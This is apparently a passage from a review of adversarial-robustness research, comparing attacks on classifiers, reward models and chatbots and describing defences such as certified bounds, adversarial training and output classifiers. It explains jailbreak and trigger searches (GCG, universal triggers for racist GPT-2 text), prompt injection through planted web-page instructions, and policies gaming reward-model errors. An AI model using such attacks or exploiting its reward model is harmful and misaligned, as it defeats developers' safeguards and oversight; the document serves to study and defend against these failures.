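L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where k sets how strict the test is. If it rejects T proposals in a row, it gives no answer. The probability of returning y on any one attempt is at most L(y | x), and if L(y | x) is above the limit, the method never returns y. Over T attempts, the probability is therefore at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y), whatever the prompt.

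For example, let N = 20, k = 5 and T = 1. If G gives each token of an off-topic response a probability of 2^(−10), the bound is 2^(100 − 200), or about 10^(−30). If G gives each token of a medical response a probability of 2^(−4), the bound is 2^20. Since no probability exceeds 1, this bound doesn't restrict the response.

Emde and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B on medical questions, with general-knowledge answers as the forbidden responses. When they set k to reject 10% of good medical answers, the bound was below 10^(−10) for at least 95% of the forbidden responses. They also measured the share of questions on a medical test that the system answered correctly without rejecting its answer. This was 73.4% without the defence, 66.7% with a bound of 10^(−5) on every forbidden response in the dataset, and 47.7% with a bound of 10^(−10).

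They suggest a bound of about 10^(−9) for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year. According to their figures, that bound would lower the score on the medical test by between 7 and 26 points. It would limit each response in the dataset to less than one appearance a year, but the responses together could appear more often.

Emde and colleagues can't calculate a useful bound on the total probability of all off-topic responses, so they certify a finite set of examples instead. A response outside that set may have a much weaker bound.

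G also captures very little of a text's meaning. "Once a year" is a reasonable answer to a question about tax returns, but G would also accept it as an answer to how often someone should shower. Emde and colleagues say that G often can't distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning, so the method can't prevent dangerous medical advice. The method keeps the chatbot on its subject but doesn't make its on-topic answers any safer.

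### Removing the dominant direction

Some defences offer no guarantee but still use the structure of classification. PuRe, the defence proposed by Wang and colleagues, changes the vectors that a language model computes for the tokens in a sentence. These vectors often vary mainly along one direction, the first principal component. PuRe finds that direction v for each sentence and removes it from the matrix of token vectors X:

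X ← X − (Xv)vᵀ.

It then combines the remaining vectors into one sentence vector, which the classifier uses to choose a label. Wang and colleagues suspect that attacks exploit the dominant direction, so removing it should make the label more stable. They train the model as usual, without attacked examples. The table shows accuracy on SST-2.

| Model | Directions removed | Without attack | Under TextFooler |
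|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 92.1% | 6.3% |
| BERT | 1 | 90.9% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | None | 93.5% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1 | 91.4% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 91.2% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 5 | 87.6% | 13.7% |

PuRe helped BERT much more than Qwen2.5, which was built to generate text but served as a classifier here. Removing one direction from Qwen2.5 didn't help against another attack, TextBugger. Wang and colleagues suggest that attacks on larger generative models spread over several directions, so removing one has less effect.

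All eight datasets used to test PuRe involve classification or multiple choice, so the results don't show whether it would work for free text. Common words tend to lie along the dominant direction, which PuRe removes, so the method could distort the probability of every next token and make the text less natural. PuRe also calculates this direction from the whole sentence, but a text generator has to predict each token without seeing the ones that follow. Adapting the method would require recalculating the direction from the earlier tokens at every step, then testing the quality of the text as well as its resistance to attack.

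## Experiments that tested scoring and generation side by side

Separate studies of scoring models and generative models are hard to compare because their attacks, budgets and definitions of failure all differ. A few research teams have tested scoring and generation in the same study. This removes some of the differences, but each study left at least one that could explain its result.

### One attack on classifiers, question answering and GPT-2

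An early example comes from Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They searched for triggers, short strings of tokens that cause a chosen failure when an attacker adds them to almost any input. If t is the trigger, x an input, f the model and ỹ the output the attacker wants, the search minimises the average loss over many inputs,

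E[ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ].

Wallace and colleagues used the same search method on three kinds of task and changed only the loss L. Like HotFlip, the method uses the gradient to find candidate token swaps, but it averages the gradient over a batch of inputs.

Adding one trigger word cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 46%. Three words cut it to 29.1%, and ten to 13%. Other classifiers judged whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On pairs where the second sentence does follow, a single added word lowered accuracy from about 90% to below 2%. On contradictory pairs, accuracy fell by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

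The question-answering models picked each answer from a paragraph by scoring every position as a possible start or end, so they were closer to classifiers than to chatbots. An attack succeeded if the model picked exactly the span that the attacker had planted in the trigger. Attacks succeeded on 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 32% of "why" questions.

The generator was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. Wallace and colleagues explain that an attacker can't force one fixed text after every input, because a good language model continues whatever the user wrote. They aimed for a type of content instead, namely racist text. They wrote thirty example statements and searched for a trigger that minimised, on average over these targets y,

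Σ log(1 − p(yᵢ | t, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)).

This sum falls as the target's tokens become more probable. Unlike −log p, the loss behind GCG, it barely rises when an already improbable token becomes even less probable. If a token's probability drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, −log p rises by 4.6, but log(1 − p) rises by only 0.01. The search can therefore abandon the exact wording of one statement with little increase in the sum, which suits the looser goal.

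Wallace and colleagues read 100 responses to the resulting trigger and found that 63% contained an explicitly racist statement. When they used only one word from the trigger, the figure was 2%. The full trigger also produced explicit racism in 58% of responses from a GPT-2 model three times as large. But the success rate now depended on how a human reader judged the text. A looser definition, which counted any text that was offensive or about race, raised the original rate from 63% to 98%.

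The attack method also worked on GPT-2, a text generator, although that model had no safety training to overcome. The success rates can't show which model was most vulnerable, because one measures lost accuracy, one counts exact matches and one comes from human labels.

The attack transferred to text generation better than its explanation did. In the sentence-pair task, the trigger words were strongly associated with particular labels in the training data. "Nobody" was the word most typical of contradictions. Wallace and colleagues lowered one model's accuracy to between 1% and 4% by adding other typical words, without searching for triggers. The question-answering models favoured answer spans that matched the type of question. When the researchers cut each question down to its question word, the "who", "when" and "where" triggers succeeded every time. They had no similar explanation for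 GPT-2's trigger, which was nonsense. Removing misleading associations from the training data might therefore protect the classifiers, but it has no obvious equivalent for GPT-2.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes a search for triggers that read naturally. It reports experiments only on sentiment analysis but claims that the approach "can be extrapolated" to language generation. The 2019 results make this plausible for the basic search, but they offer less support for natural-sounding triggers, since the one that worked on GPT-2 was gibberish.

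### Does size help both kinds of model?

Howe and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They built classifiers from ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. There were six classification tasks:

- Spam asks whether an email is spam.
- IMDB asks whether a film review is positive.
- Helpful asks in which of two conversations the assistant is more helpful.
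- Harmless asks in which of two conversations the assistant is more harmless.
- PasswordMatch asks whether two strings are the same.
- WordLength asks which of two words is longer.

They ran the Qwen2.5 classifiers only on the first four. For the generative task, they sent harmful requests from StrongREJECT to the chat versions of Qwen2.5, and GPT-4o judged whether the model had answered.

All three attacks add tokens at the end of the input. One tries up to 1,280 random sets of ten tokens, GCG optimises ten tokens, and BEAST adds 25. The generative results cover only GCG.

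Larger classifiers were more robust on some tasks but not others. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On WordLength, size made no difference, and on Spam a larger model was sometimes easier to attack. With Qwen2.5, size seemed to help on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful. On the generative task, robustness increased with every step up in size across the five chat models. If size had no effect, five models would fall in this order less than 1% of the time.

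Attack strength differed between tasks. On the Pythia classifiers, for example, Howe and colleagues ran GCG for ten rounds on Spam and IMDB but only two on Helpful and Harmless, to avoid success rates near 0% or 100%. Trends within a task are therefore meaningful, but success rates can't be compared across tasks. These attacks were also weak compared with those of Geisler and colleagues, who used 500 rounds on chatbots.

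### The safety-training confound

Howe and colleagues attribute the steadier trend to safety training, which only the chat models had received. They base this on a separate experiment in which they gave the classifiers adversarial training, and larger classifiers needed fewer examples to reach the same robustness. If safety training works the same way, a given amount of it should protect a large chat model more than a small one.

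After adversarial training that used 0.001% as much computation as the model's original training, larger classifiers were generally harder to attack in the two cases plotted, Pythia on Spam and Qwen2.5 on Harmless. In this respect, they resembled the chat models more than classifiers without adversarial training did.

Another of their findings fits the explanation less well. Adversarial training preserved the advantage that larger classifiers started with but did not increase it. If safety training also only preserves an existing advantage, it can't have created the trend among the chat models.

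The chat models also differed before any attack. The smallest refused about 56% of the harmful requests and the largest about 98%, whereas the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 classifiers were equally accurate on Spam (99.5%). If a model only narrowly refuses a request, a weak attack is probably enough to make it answer. Howe and colleagues counted only requests that a model had refused before the attack, but this probably didn't create the trend. The requests that the smallest model refused were presumably the easiest to refuse, which should have made it look more robust.

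The confound is hard to remove because an attacker has few refusals to overturn in a generator without safety training. One option is to compare models without safety training on a generative task unrelated to safety, such as writing the answer to a sum. Another is to turn the safety-trained chat models into classifiers by replacing their last layer. If robustness then improved steadily with model size on classification too, the safety training would be the likely cause.

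Howe and colleagues write that their initial results on generative models show "similar behavior" to those on classifiers. This is loosely true, since the GCG attack worked on both and larger models were often more robust. But their main finding about size is that it doesn't reliably help without safety training, and the generative task is the only one where it helped at every step. The chat models look more like the adversarially trained classifiers, although they were trained differently. The similarity is therefore better read as a hypothesis than as a result, and Howe and colleagues call for tests on a wider range of generative models.

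### What they measured only on classifiers

The most consistent pattern in the study concerns the attacker's budget. Let ρ be the attack success rate and κ the computation spent on the attack. Howe and colleagues fitted the line

log₁₀( ρ / (1 − ρ) ) = a · log₁₀ κ + b.

Attack success rates rose smoothly with the attacker's computation across models, sizes and attacks, even where model size had no consistent effect. When the success rate is low, ten times as much computation multiplies it by about 10^a, where a measures how quickly success rises with computation. With a = 0.5, a success rate of 1% rises to about 3%. No such curve was reported for the chat models. It would be harder to interpret for a chatbot, because a longer search can also find more of the judge's mistakes.

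They also tested adversarial training only on classifiers. In each round, they used the current version of the model to attack 200 training examples and added the results to a pool. The model then trained on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some clean, with recent and successful attacks more likely to be included. They strengthened the attack during training, from 8 iterations of GCG to 64.

After five rounds of training, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Further training brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, as it did for the scoring models that Tamber and colleagues trained.

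The protection also held against GCG with 128 rounds and against BEAST, a weaker attack. Conversely, training on random tokens cut GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped larger models less.

Moving the added tokens, which had always come at the end of the text during training, was a harder test. When Howe and colleagues inserted them 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while some smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, none of the models was reliably protected. The test was resource-intensive, so they ran it only once per model. Still, the failure is striking because only the position of the tokens had changed, not the attack method. Tamber and colleagues found that protection carried over only weakly between token swaps and injected sentences, but those attacks differ from each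 other much more.

Someone could run the same test on a chatbot by training it against GCG strings placed after the request and then attacking it with strings placed before the request. They would first have to check that the second attack works on the chatbot before this training. ARCA, for example, rarely succeeded against LLaMA when the attacker's tokens came before the question, so a low success rate after training could simply mean that the attack was too weak in that position.

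Howe and colleagues also compared the computation needed for attack and defence. When a developer doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before to keep a success rate of 2%, so the attacker had the advantage at any fixed model size. That advantage shrank as models grew, and defenders might eventually overtake attackers if the trend continues. This forecast applies to classifiers facing known attacks, and the balance was even worse for the defender when the attack or its position changed.

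### Longer reasoning when the rules are clear or unclear

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, kept the output type the same and varied how clearly they could define a failure. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, two models from 2024 that reason step by step before they answer. As a defence, they let the models reason for longer, with no adversarial training for these tasks.

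Some of the tasks were arithmetic problems. The attacker could write anything in a marked part of the prompt, which the model was instructed to ignore, and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or the correct answer times 7. Each problem has one correct answer, so a simple test can check whether the attack succeeded. In another task, the model had to answer a question from a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions to output a particular word. A grading model judged whether the attack had worked, and it agreed with human graders every time.

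Responses to harmful requests were harder to grade. If someone asks for help with plagiarism, for example, it can be unclear whether the response gives only general information or enough detail to be useful. Even human graders often disagreed.

On the clear tasks, attacks generally succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The rate sometimes rose at first, apparently because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all. Results on the harmful requests were mixed. Attackers who used another language model to rewrite the request often found a wording that the target model could answer without clearly breaking the rules. More reasoning did not make this attack less successful.

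The clarity of the rules may explain the difference, but the tasks differed in other ways too. In the arithmetic problems, the attacker controlled only part of the prompt, and the prompt contained the rule the model had to follow. With harmful requests, the attacker wrote the whole prompt, and the rules came from the model's safety training.

An internal OpenAI test of rules that leave little room for interpretation is a better comparison. The attacker could write the whole prompt in this test too, but Zaremba and colleagues count it among the clear tasks, where longer reasoning helped. The attacker's freedom therefore can't fully explain the poor result on harmful requests. However, the rules in the two tests differed in more than clarity.

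Measurement may also be part of the problem. If graders can't agree on 5% of the responses and count them as harmful, the reported success rate can't fall below 5% as long as the model keeps giving such responses, even if they contain only permitted information. Vague rules make it harder both for the model to behave correctly and for graders to tell whether it has.

Zaremba and colleagues write that to respond safely under attack, a model must separate instructions from other text, have rules to follow, know those rules, and apply them to unusual cases. Their results concern only the last requirement. Tests of rerankers are similarly limited, because the input already separates the query from the passage and one rule covers every case. Findings from rerankers may therefore help explain why a model misapplies a clear rule, but they are of little use in deciding what a chatbot should do when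 the rule is vague.

Later studies qualify the benefits of longer reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning can also protect smaller open models, but that it consistently makes them less robust if the intermediate reasoning steps are accessible. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that some training on attacked data increases the benefit.

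The scoring models that Tamber et al. and Howe et al. tested don't write out any reasoning, so they have no reasoning to lengthen. The o1 experiments are useful here mainly because they suggest that a clear definition of failure matters even when every model tested writes text.

### Reading the same model in two ways

A multiple-choice question allows a closer comparison, because researchers can use the same model as a scorer or as a generator. They can compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token, or let the model write a response and record the option it gives. The two methods can disagree. If a chatbot gives "A" a probability of 0.02 and "B" 0.01, the first method records A, even if the chatbot's response starts with "The" and goes on to state that the correct answer is B.

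*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared how robust written answers and first-token probabilities were to changes in the wording of the questions or the order of the options. When the two methods often disagreed, the written answers were more robust, and the difference was larger the more often they disagreed.

This comparison is well controlled because the model and the question stay the same. It suggests that measuring only the scores could underestimate how robust the written answers are. But the changes were not designed to cause errors, and a deliberate attack on the written answers might give a different result. The first-token method also relies on tokens that a chatbot may have been unlikely to write, whereas a reranker or reward model is trained to produce its score, so its scores may be more stable.

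In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua and colleagues (2025) examined how the scoring rule affects measured prompt sensitivity, which is how much a model's results change with the wording of the prompt. They found that much of the apparent sensitivity came from rules that compare answer probabilities or require an exact match. When a language model judged the answers, results varied much less between prompts.

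Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with each of two prompts, but with the second prompt it writes 15 of the correct answers as words instead of digits. An exact-match rule that expects digits gives scores of 80% and 65%, although the model was right equally often. A judge that accepts both forms removes the difference. But a lenient judge could accept wrong answers, so a smaller difference isn't always more accurate.

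### Attacks on a one-word answer

Tamber and colleagues illustrate their attacks on Gemma-3-27B-it, a generative chatbot with 27 billion parameters. The prompt contains a question about which of three racial groups is the worst, an instruction to answer with one word, and then a paragraph about the groups. The attack can edit only this paragraph, and it searches for edits that make one of the three possible answers more probable.

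Each of the three perturbation attacks produced its target word, one after 56 string edits, one after 84 gradient-guided swaps and one after 45 masked-model swaps. The target words differed, so these counts don't show which attack is fastest.

The one-word format makes the generator nearly a classifier, since there are only three possible answers and a program can check which one the model gave. The attack also optimises almost exactly what counts as success, unlike attacks that aim for an agreeable opening. But the chatbot could still refuse to choose, which a classifier can't do.

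The examples show that search methods used on scoring models can also work on a fairly large chatbot. But they are single successes, so they don't provide a success rate, and they don't test a defence. They also provide little evidence about longer responses, and the same is true of the GPT 5.1 example, since that model only had to give a relevance grade from 0 to 3.

The table compares the studies by what they held constant and what else could explain their results.

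| Study | Models | Held constant | Result | Main confound or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Classifiers, question-answering models that pick a span, GPT-2 | Search method | Triggers worked on all three kinds of model | Each task had its own loss and measure of success |
| Howe and colleagues | Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers, Qwen2.5 chat models | Attack method (GCG), and model family for Qwen2.5 | Size helped unevenly on classifiers and steadily on chat models | Only the chat models had safety training |
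| Zaremba and colleagues | o1-preview and o1-mini | Models and type of output in the text tasks | Longer reasoning helped on clear tasks, with mixed results on harmful requests | The rules and, in most comparisons, the attacker's control also differed |
| *Look at the Text* | Chat models | Model and question | Written answers were more robust than first-token probabilities when the two often disagreed | No deliberate attacks |
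| Hua and colleagues | Language models | Models and prompts | A judge reduced the apparent sensitivity to wording | No deliberate attacks, and the judge could hide errors |
| Tamber and colleagues (illustrations) | Gemma-3-27B-it | Search methods from their tests of scoring models | Three attacks each produced the chosen word | One success per attack, with only three possible answers |

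## How a scoring model's robustness affects the generator that depends on it

Developers use reward models to train generators, and they use other scorers to choose what a generator reads and which of its responses people see. Errors by any of these scorers can affect the generator's output.

### How training magnifies a reward error

In RLHF, the policy should earn high rewards without drifting too far from the model it started as, π_ref. Training therefore aims to maximise

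E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence measures drift as the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's own responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the policy that achieves the best balance:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose two responses are equally good, but one contains a stock phrase that the reward model overrates by 0.5. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that response relative to the other by e^5, or about 148. If hardening the reward model cuts the error to 0.1, the factor is e^1, or about 2.7. If the overrated response started with a probability of 0.1% and all others earn the same reward, the larger error raises its probability to about 13% and the smaller one to 0.27%. Partial hardening can therefore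 greatly reduce how often a policy produces overrated responses, even if a determined attacker could still fool the reward model.

The starting model also affects which scoring errors the policy exploits. A response garbled by a hundred token swaps might be 10^100 times less likely than the original. With β = 0.1, it would need an extra reward of 23 to become equally likely. A policy near this optimum is much more likely to exploit a common phrase than the garbled text that a long search produces.

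### Too much optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised for too long against an imperfect reward. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which were used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised GPT-3 policies against a smaller reward model and used the large model's score, called the "gold" reward, as the measure of true quality.

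They tried reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curves were approximately

- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling
- d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the method and the reward model. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and the whole gain has gone when d reaches 5. Halving b doubles both the height of the peak and the value of d at which it occurs.

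Simple random error can't explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the small model's score were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with a quarter of the gold reward's variance. On average, 80% of any gain in the score would then be real, so the gold reward would rise with the score. The policies must have exploited errors that don't fit this pattern, perhaps on responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

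Larger reward models and more preference data both raised the gold reward. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold reward at a given amount of drift. This result suggests that a drift penalty can't replace a better reward model, though Gao and colleagues warn that it may depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of the amount of training data with newer models. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. For each trained model, they found the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. This peak rose in line with √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest model.

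Both functions grow slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%, so collecting more of the same data improves the result slowly. The theory behind the formula assumes developers choose which responses to compare without information about their rewards. Adversarial training looks for responses the reward model gets wrong, so this limit may not apply to it.

### Policies trained with hardened reward models

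Tamber and colleagues trained policies from Llama chat models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each policy learned from a reward model built on the same Llama model, either without adversarial training or with combined training at medium or high strength. Policies tended to drift less when their reward models had received combined training, and they drifted least when that training was at high strength.

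Gemini 3 Flash compared the 8-billion-parameter policies by judging pairs of their responses to 1,774 benchmark prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. The table shows how the policies trained with hardened reward models did against the policy trained with an ordinary one.

| Adversarial training of the reward model | β | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium strength | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
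| High strength | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| Medium strength | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High strength | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

All four differences are statistically significant but small. If a tie counts as half a win, the high-strength policy at β = 0.01 scored 52%. Most of the improvement over the original Llama model came from RLHF itself. At β = 0.01, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model beat the original in 55.5% of comparisons and lost 39.2%, while the high-strength policy won 57.7% and lost 37.3%.

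The high-strength reward model had a higher loss on held-out preference data than the ordinary one but produced a better policy. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well. The newer result suggests that adversarial training can improve a reward model in ways that held-out loss doesn't measure.

The smaller drift is weaker evidence than the judge's preferences, because a policy may also drift less when its reward model gives it less to learn. The judge is also a language model, so it may share some of the reward model's errors, such as overrating a certain style. Tamber and colleagues tested only combined training in this experiment, so it's unclear which of the training's four parts helped.

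### Training a policy to find the errors

The edits and injected sentences that Tamber and colleagues used may be quite unlike anything a policy would write. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to find a reward model's errors instead. Their method, Adv-RM, uses the reward model under attack, R₁, and another reward model, R₂. The attacking policy earns

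R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), with λ usually greater than 1,

provided that R₁ rates the response above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Otherwise, the policy earns much less. It therefore learns to write responses that R₁ rates well and R₂ rates very badly.

The researchers kept only responses with an unusually large gap between the two ratings. They paired each one with an ordinary response, labelled the ordinary response as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data. Then they retrained the reward model from scratch and repeated the process once.

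Nobody checks the labels of the added pairs, so the method relies on the gap being a sign of poor quality. In a test with a gold reward model, the gap had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation for the attacking policy's responses (−0.70). The method can't detect errors that both reward models make.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred a response that the judge considered worse. The table shows success rates as judged by two language models and by human raters, who assessed 50 examples per method. The last column shows the human-rated results for TextFooler, the synonym attack designed for classifiers.

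| Reward model | Adv-RM, humans | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | TextFooler, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83.0% | 71% | 24% | 13.2% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 78.9% | 76% | 82% | 17.9% |

TextFooler's low success rates don't show that reward models resist word swaps, because it tried at most 100 versions of each response. Tamber and colleagues tried up to 131,072 and defined success differently. The choice of judge also strongly affected the results for the 70-billion-parameter model, since Llama 405B missed most of the failures that people saw.

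Each reward model had its own weakness, and attacks on one rarely worked on another. The Skywork model overrated responses that simply repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron overrated long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model overrated text without punctuation.

An ordinary policy would probably write such text less often. Bukharin and colleagues also trained policies on the ordinary reward for three times as long as was best for quality. By the human ratings, only 18% to 24% of cases were successful attacks, and many of the responses were still good apart from quirks such as too much formatting.

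Hardening the reward model with Adv-RM mainly made policy training more stable. With real preference data, policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF. In the test with a gold reward model, the best policy was only slightly better than without Adv-RM. The two rounds of Adv-RM tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 hours on A100 chips. Using many more than 1,000 adversarial examples made the policies worse, probably because the examples were too similar.

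After two rounds, the attack no longer worked on the hardened reward model, though a different attack might still succeed. Both studies suggest that hardening a reward model makes it more difficult for a policy to exploit and modestly improves the quality of the policy's responses.

### Would these policies resist attacked prompts?

Both studies measured the quality of the finished policies' responses to ordinary prompts, mostly with language models as judges. Neither study attacked the policies, so they don't show whether a hardened reward model leads to a policy that is harder to attack.

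The formula for the best policy shows how a reward model's robustness could affect the generator. Suppose an attacked prompt x̃ makes the starting model equally likely to refuse and to give a harmful answer. If the reward model still scores the refusal one point higher and β is 0.1, the best policy gives the harmful answer a probability of about 0.005%. But if the attack also makes the reward model score both responses equally, the probability stays at 50%.

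The reward model has to score responses correctly when someone has changed the prompt. Tamber and colleagues mostly trained their reward models to handle changes to the response. Only the embedding-space part of the training also altered the prompt, and only slightly.

The formula also describes the best policy for every possible prompt, but training covers only some of them. A policy that is never trained on anything like an attack may not learn to refuse under attack, even if its reward model would have scored the refusal correctly. Researchers could test whether a hardened reward model produces a more robust policy by including attacked prompts in RLHF, training one policy with a hardened reward model and another with an ordinary one, and then attacking both with the same budget.

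### The reward hidden in a policy

Taking logarithms in the formula for the best policy and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons between those responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) used this to derive the DPO loss. Any policy π has an implicit reward, β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], and can therefore serve as a scoring model.

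Findings about reward models don't necessarily apply to policies, because the implicit reward measures how much more likely a response has become since the start of training, while the policy's output depends on how likely the response is now. Suppose response A has an implicit reward one point higher than response B, with β = 0.1. Training has then multiplied A's odds relative to B by about 22,000. If A started out a billion times less likely than B, B is still about 45,000 times as likely as A after training, even though the implicit reward ranks A first.

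In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give an example of this difference. They trained a language model on pairs of proposed routes through a network of points, where a correct route visits every point once and returns to the start. The model's implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, but when the same model had to write a route itself, it never produced a correct one.

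They also compared implicit rewards with explicit ones, which come from a separate last layer. Both kinds of reward model started from the same six language models and used the same data and loss. The table shows how often each kind ranked the better response first after training on general chat data.

| Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chat responses like those in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
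| The same test with paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The explicit reward was more accurate on chat responses, including reworded ones, while the implicit reward did better on new subjects. In a simpler test, Razin and colleagues trained the models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed. When they paraphrased those responses, the explicit reward was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

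They attribute the difference to the fact that an explicit reward depends on the network's internal representation of the response, which is often similar for texts with similar meanings, while an implicit reward depends more on the exact tokens. Training that makes "Yes" more likely and "No" less likely may not affect how the model treats "Sure" and "Nope". Training can even lower the reward of a paraphrase, because the paraphrase and the original wording compete for probability at the same token position.

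This suggests that word swaps might fool an implicit reward more easily than an explicit one. Razin and colleagues didn't test that; they measured accuracy on paraphrases and translations not chosen to cause errors. Their implicit rewards also came from training directly on preference pairs, so the results don't show whether a policy trained by RLHF loses the robustness of its reward model. Researchers could run the perturbation attacks of Tamber and colleagues on both kinds of reward to measure any difference.

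Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits policies trained directly on preferences, when GPT-4 judges quality.

### Scorers around a finished generator

Scoring models can also affect what people see without changing the generator. In best-of-n sampling, a reward model is used to choose one of n responses. The probability of returning any given response is at most n times its original probability, which limits the damage from an error in the reward model. With n = 16, a badly overrated response with an original probability of 0.001 appears at most 1.6% of the time, compared with 13% in the earlier training example. With n = 1,000, it can appear up to 63% of the time, so a less robust reward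 model is safer with a small n.

Best-of-n sampling can also protect against an attacked prompt. If the attack makes 90% of responses harmful, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 independent samples is harmless, and a robust reward model could select it. If 99.9% are harmful, the chance is only 1.6%. The reward model can't correct a fault that all the responses share. It also has to score them correctly even though its input usually includes the attacked prompt.

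In an assistant that answers from retrieved passages, a retriever and a reranker determine what the generator reads. Hardening them can keep out irrelevant passages that contain a copy of the query, but it does less about a relevant passage with an unwanted sentence in it. Tamber and colleagues penalise the model only if the sentence raises the passage's score, so the passage can stay near the top and the generator will still read the sentence. A reranker trained to judge relevance also can't be expected to recognise false information in a relevant passage. Either the generator has to handle such passages safely, or the system has to limit how much any one passage can influence the answer.

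Developers can also place a classifier before or after the generator. A classifier that reads only the prompt can block a request it recognises as harmful, but it can't stop a harmful response to a prompt that looks harmless. One that reads the response can catch that response, but only if it recognises the harm. Findings about scoring models apply directly to both kinds of classifier, including the finding that training against one kind of attack protects poorly against another.

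A classifier adds less protection when it fails on the same inputs as the generator. Suppose a chatbot responds harmfully to 2% of attacked prompts and a classifier catches 90% of harmful responses in general. If the classifier is equally likely to miss any harmful response, the rate of harmful responses that reach the user falls to 0.2%. If the prompts that fool the chatbot also tend to produce responses that the classifier misses, the rate could stay close to 2%. Developers therefore need to test the two together. They also need to count the harmless responses that the classifier blocks.
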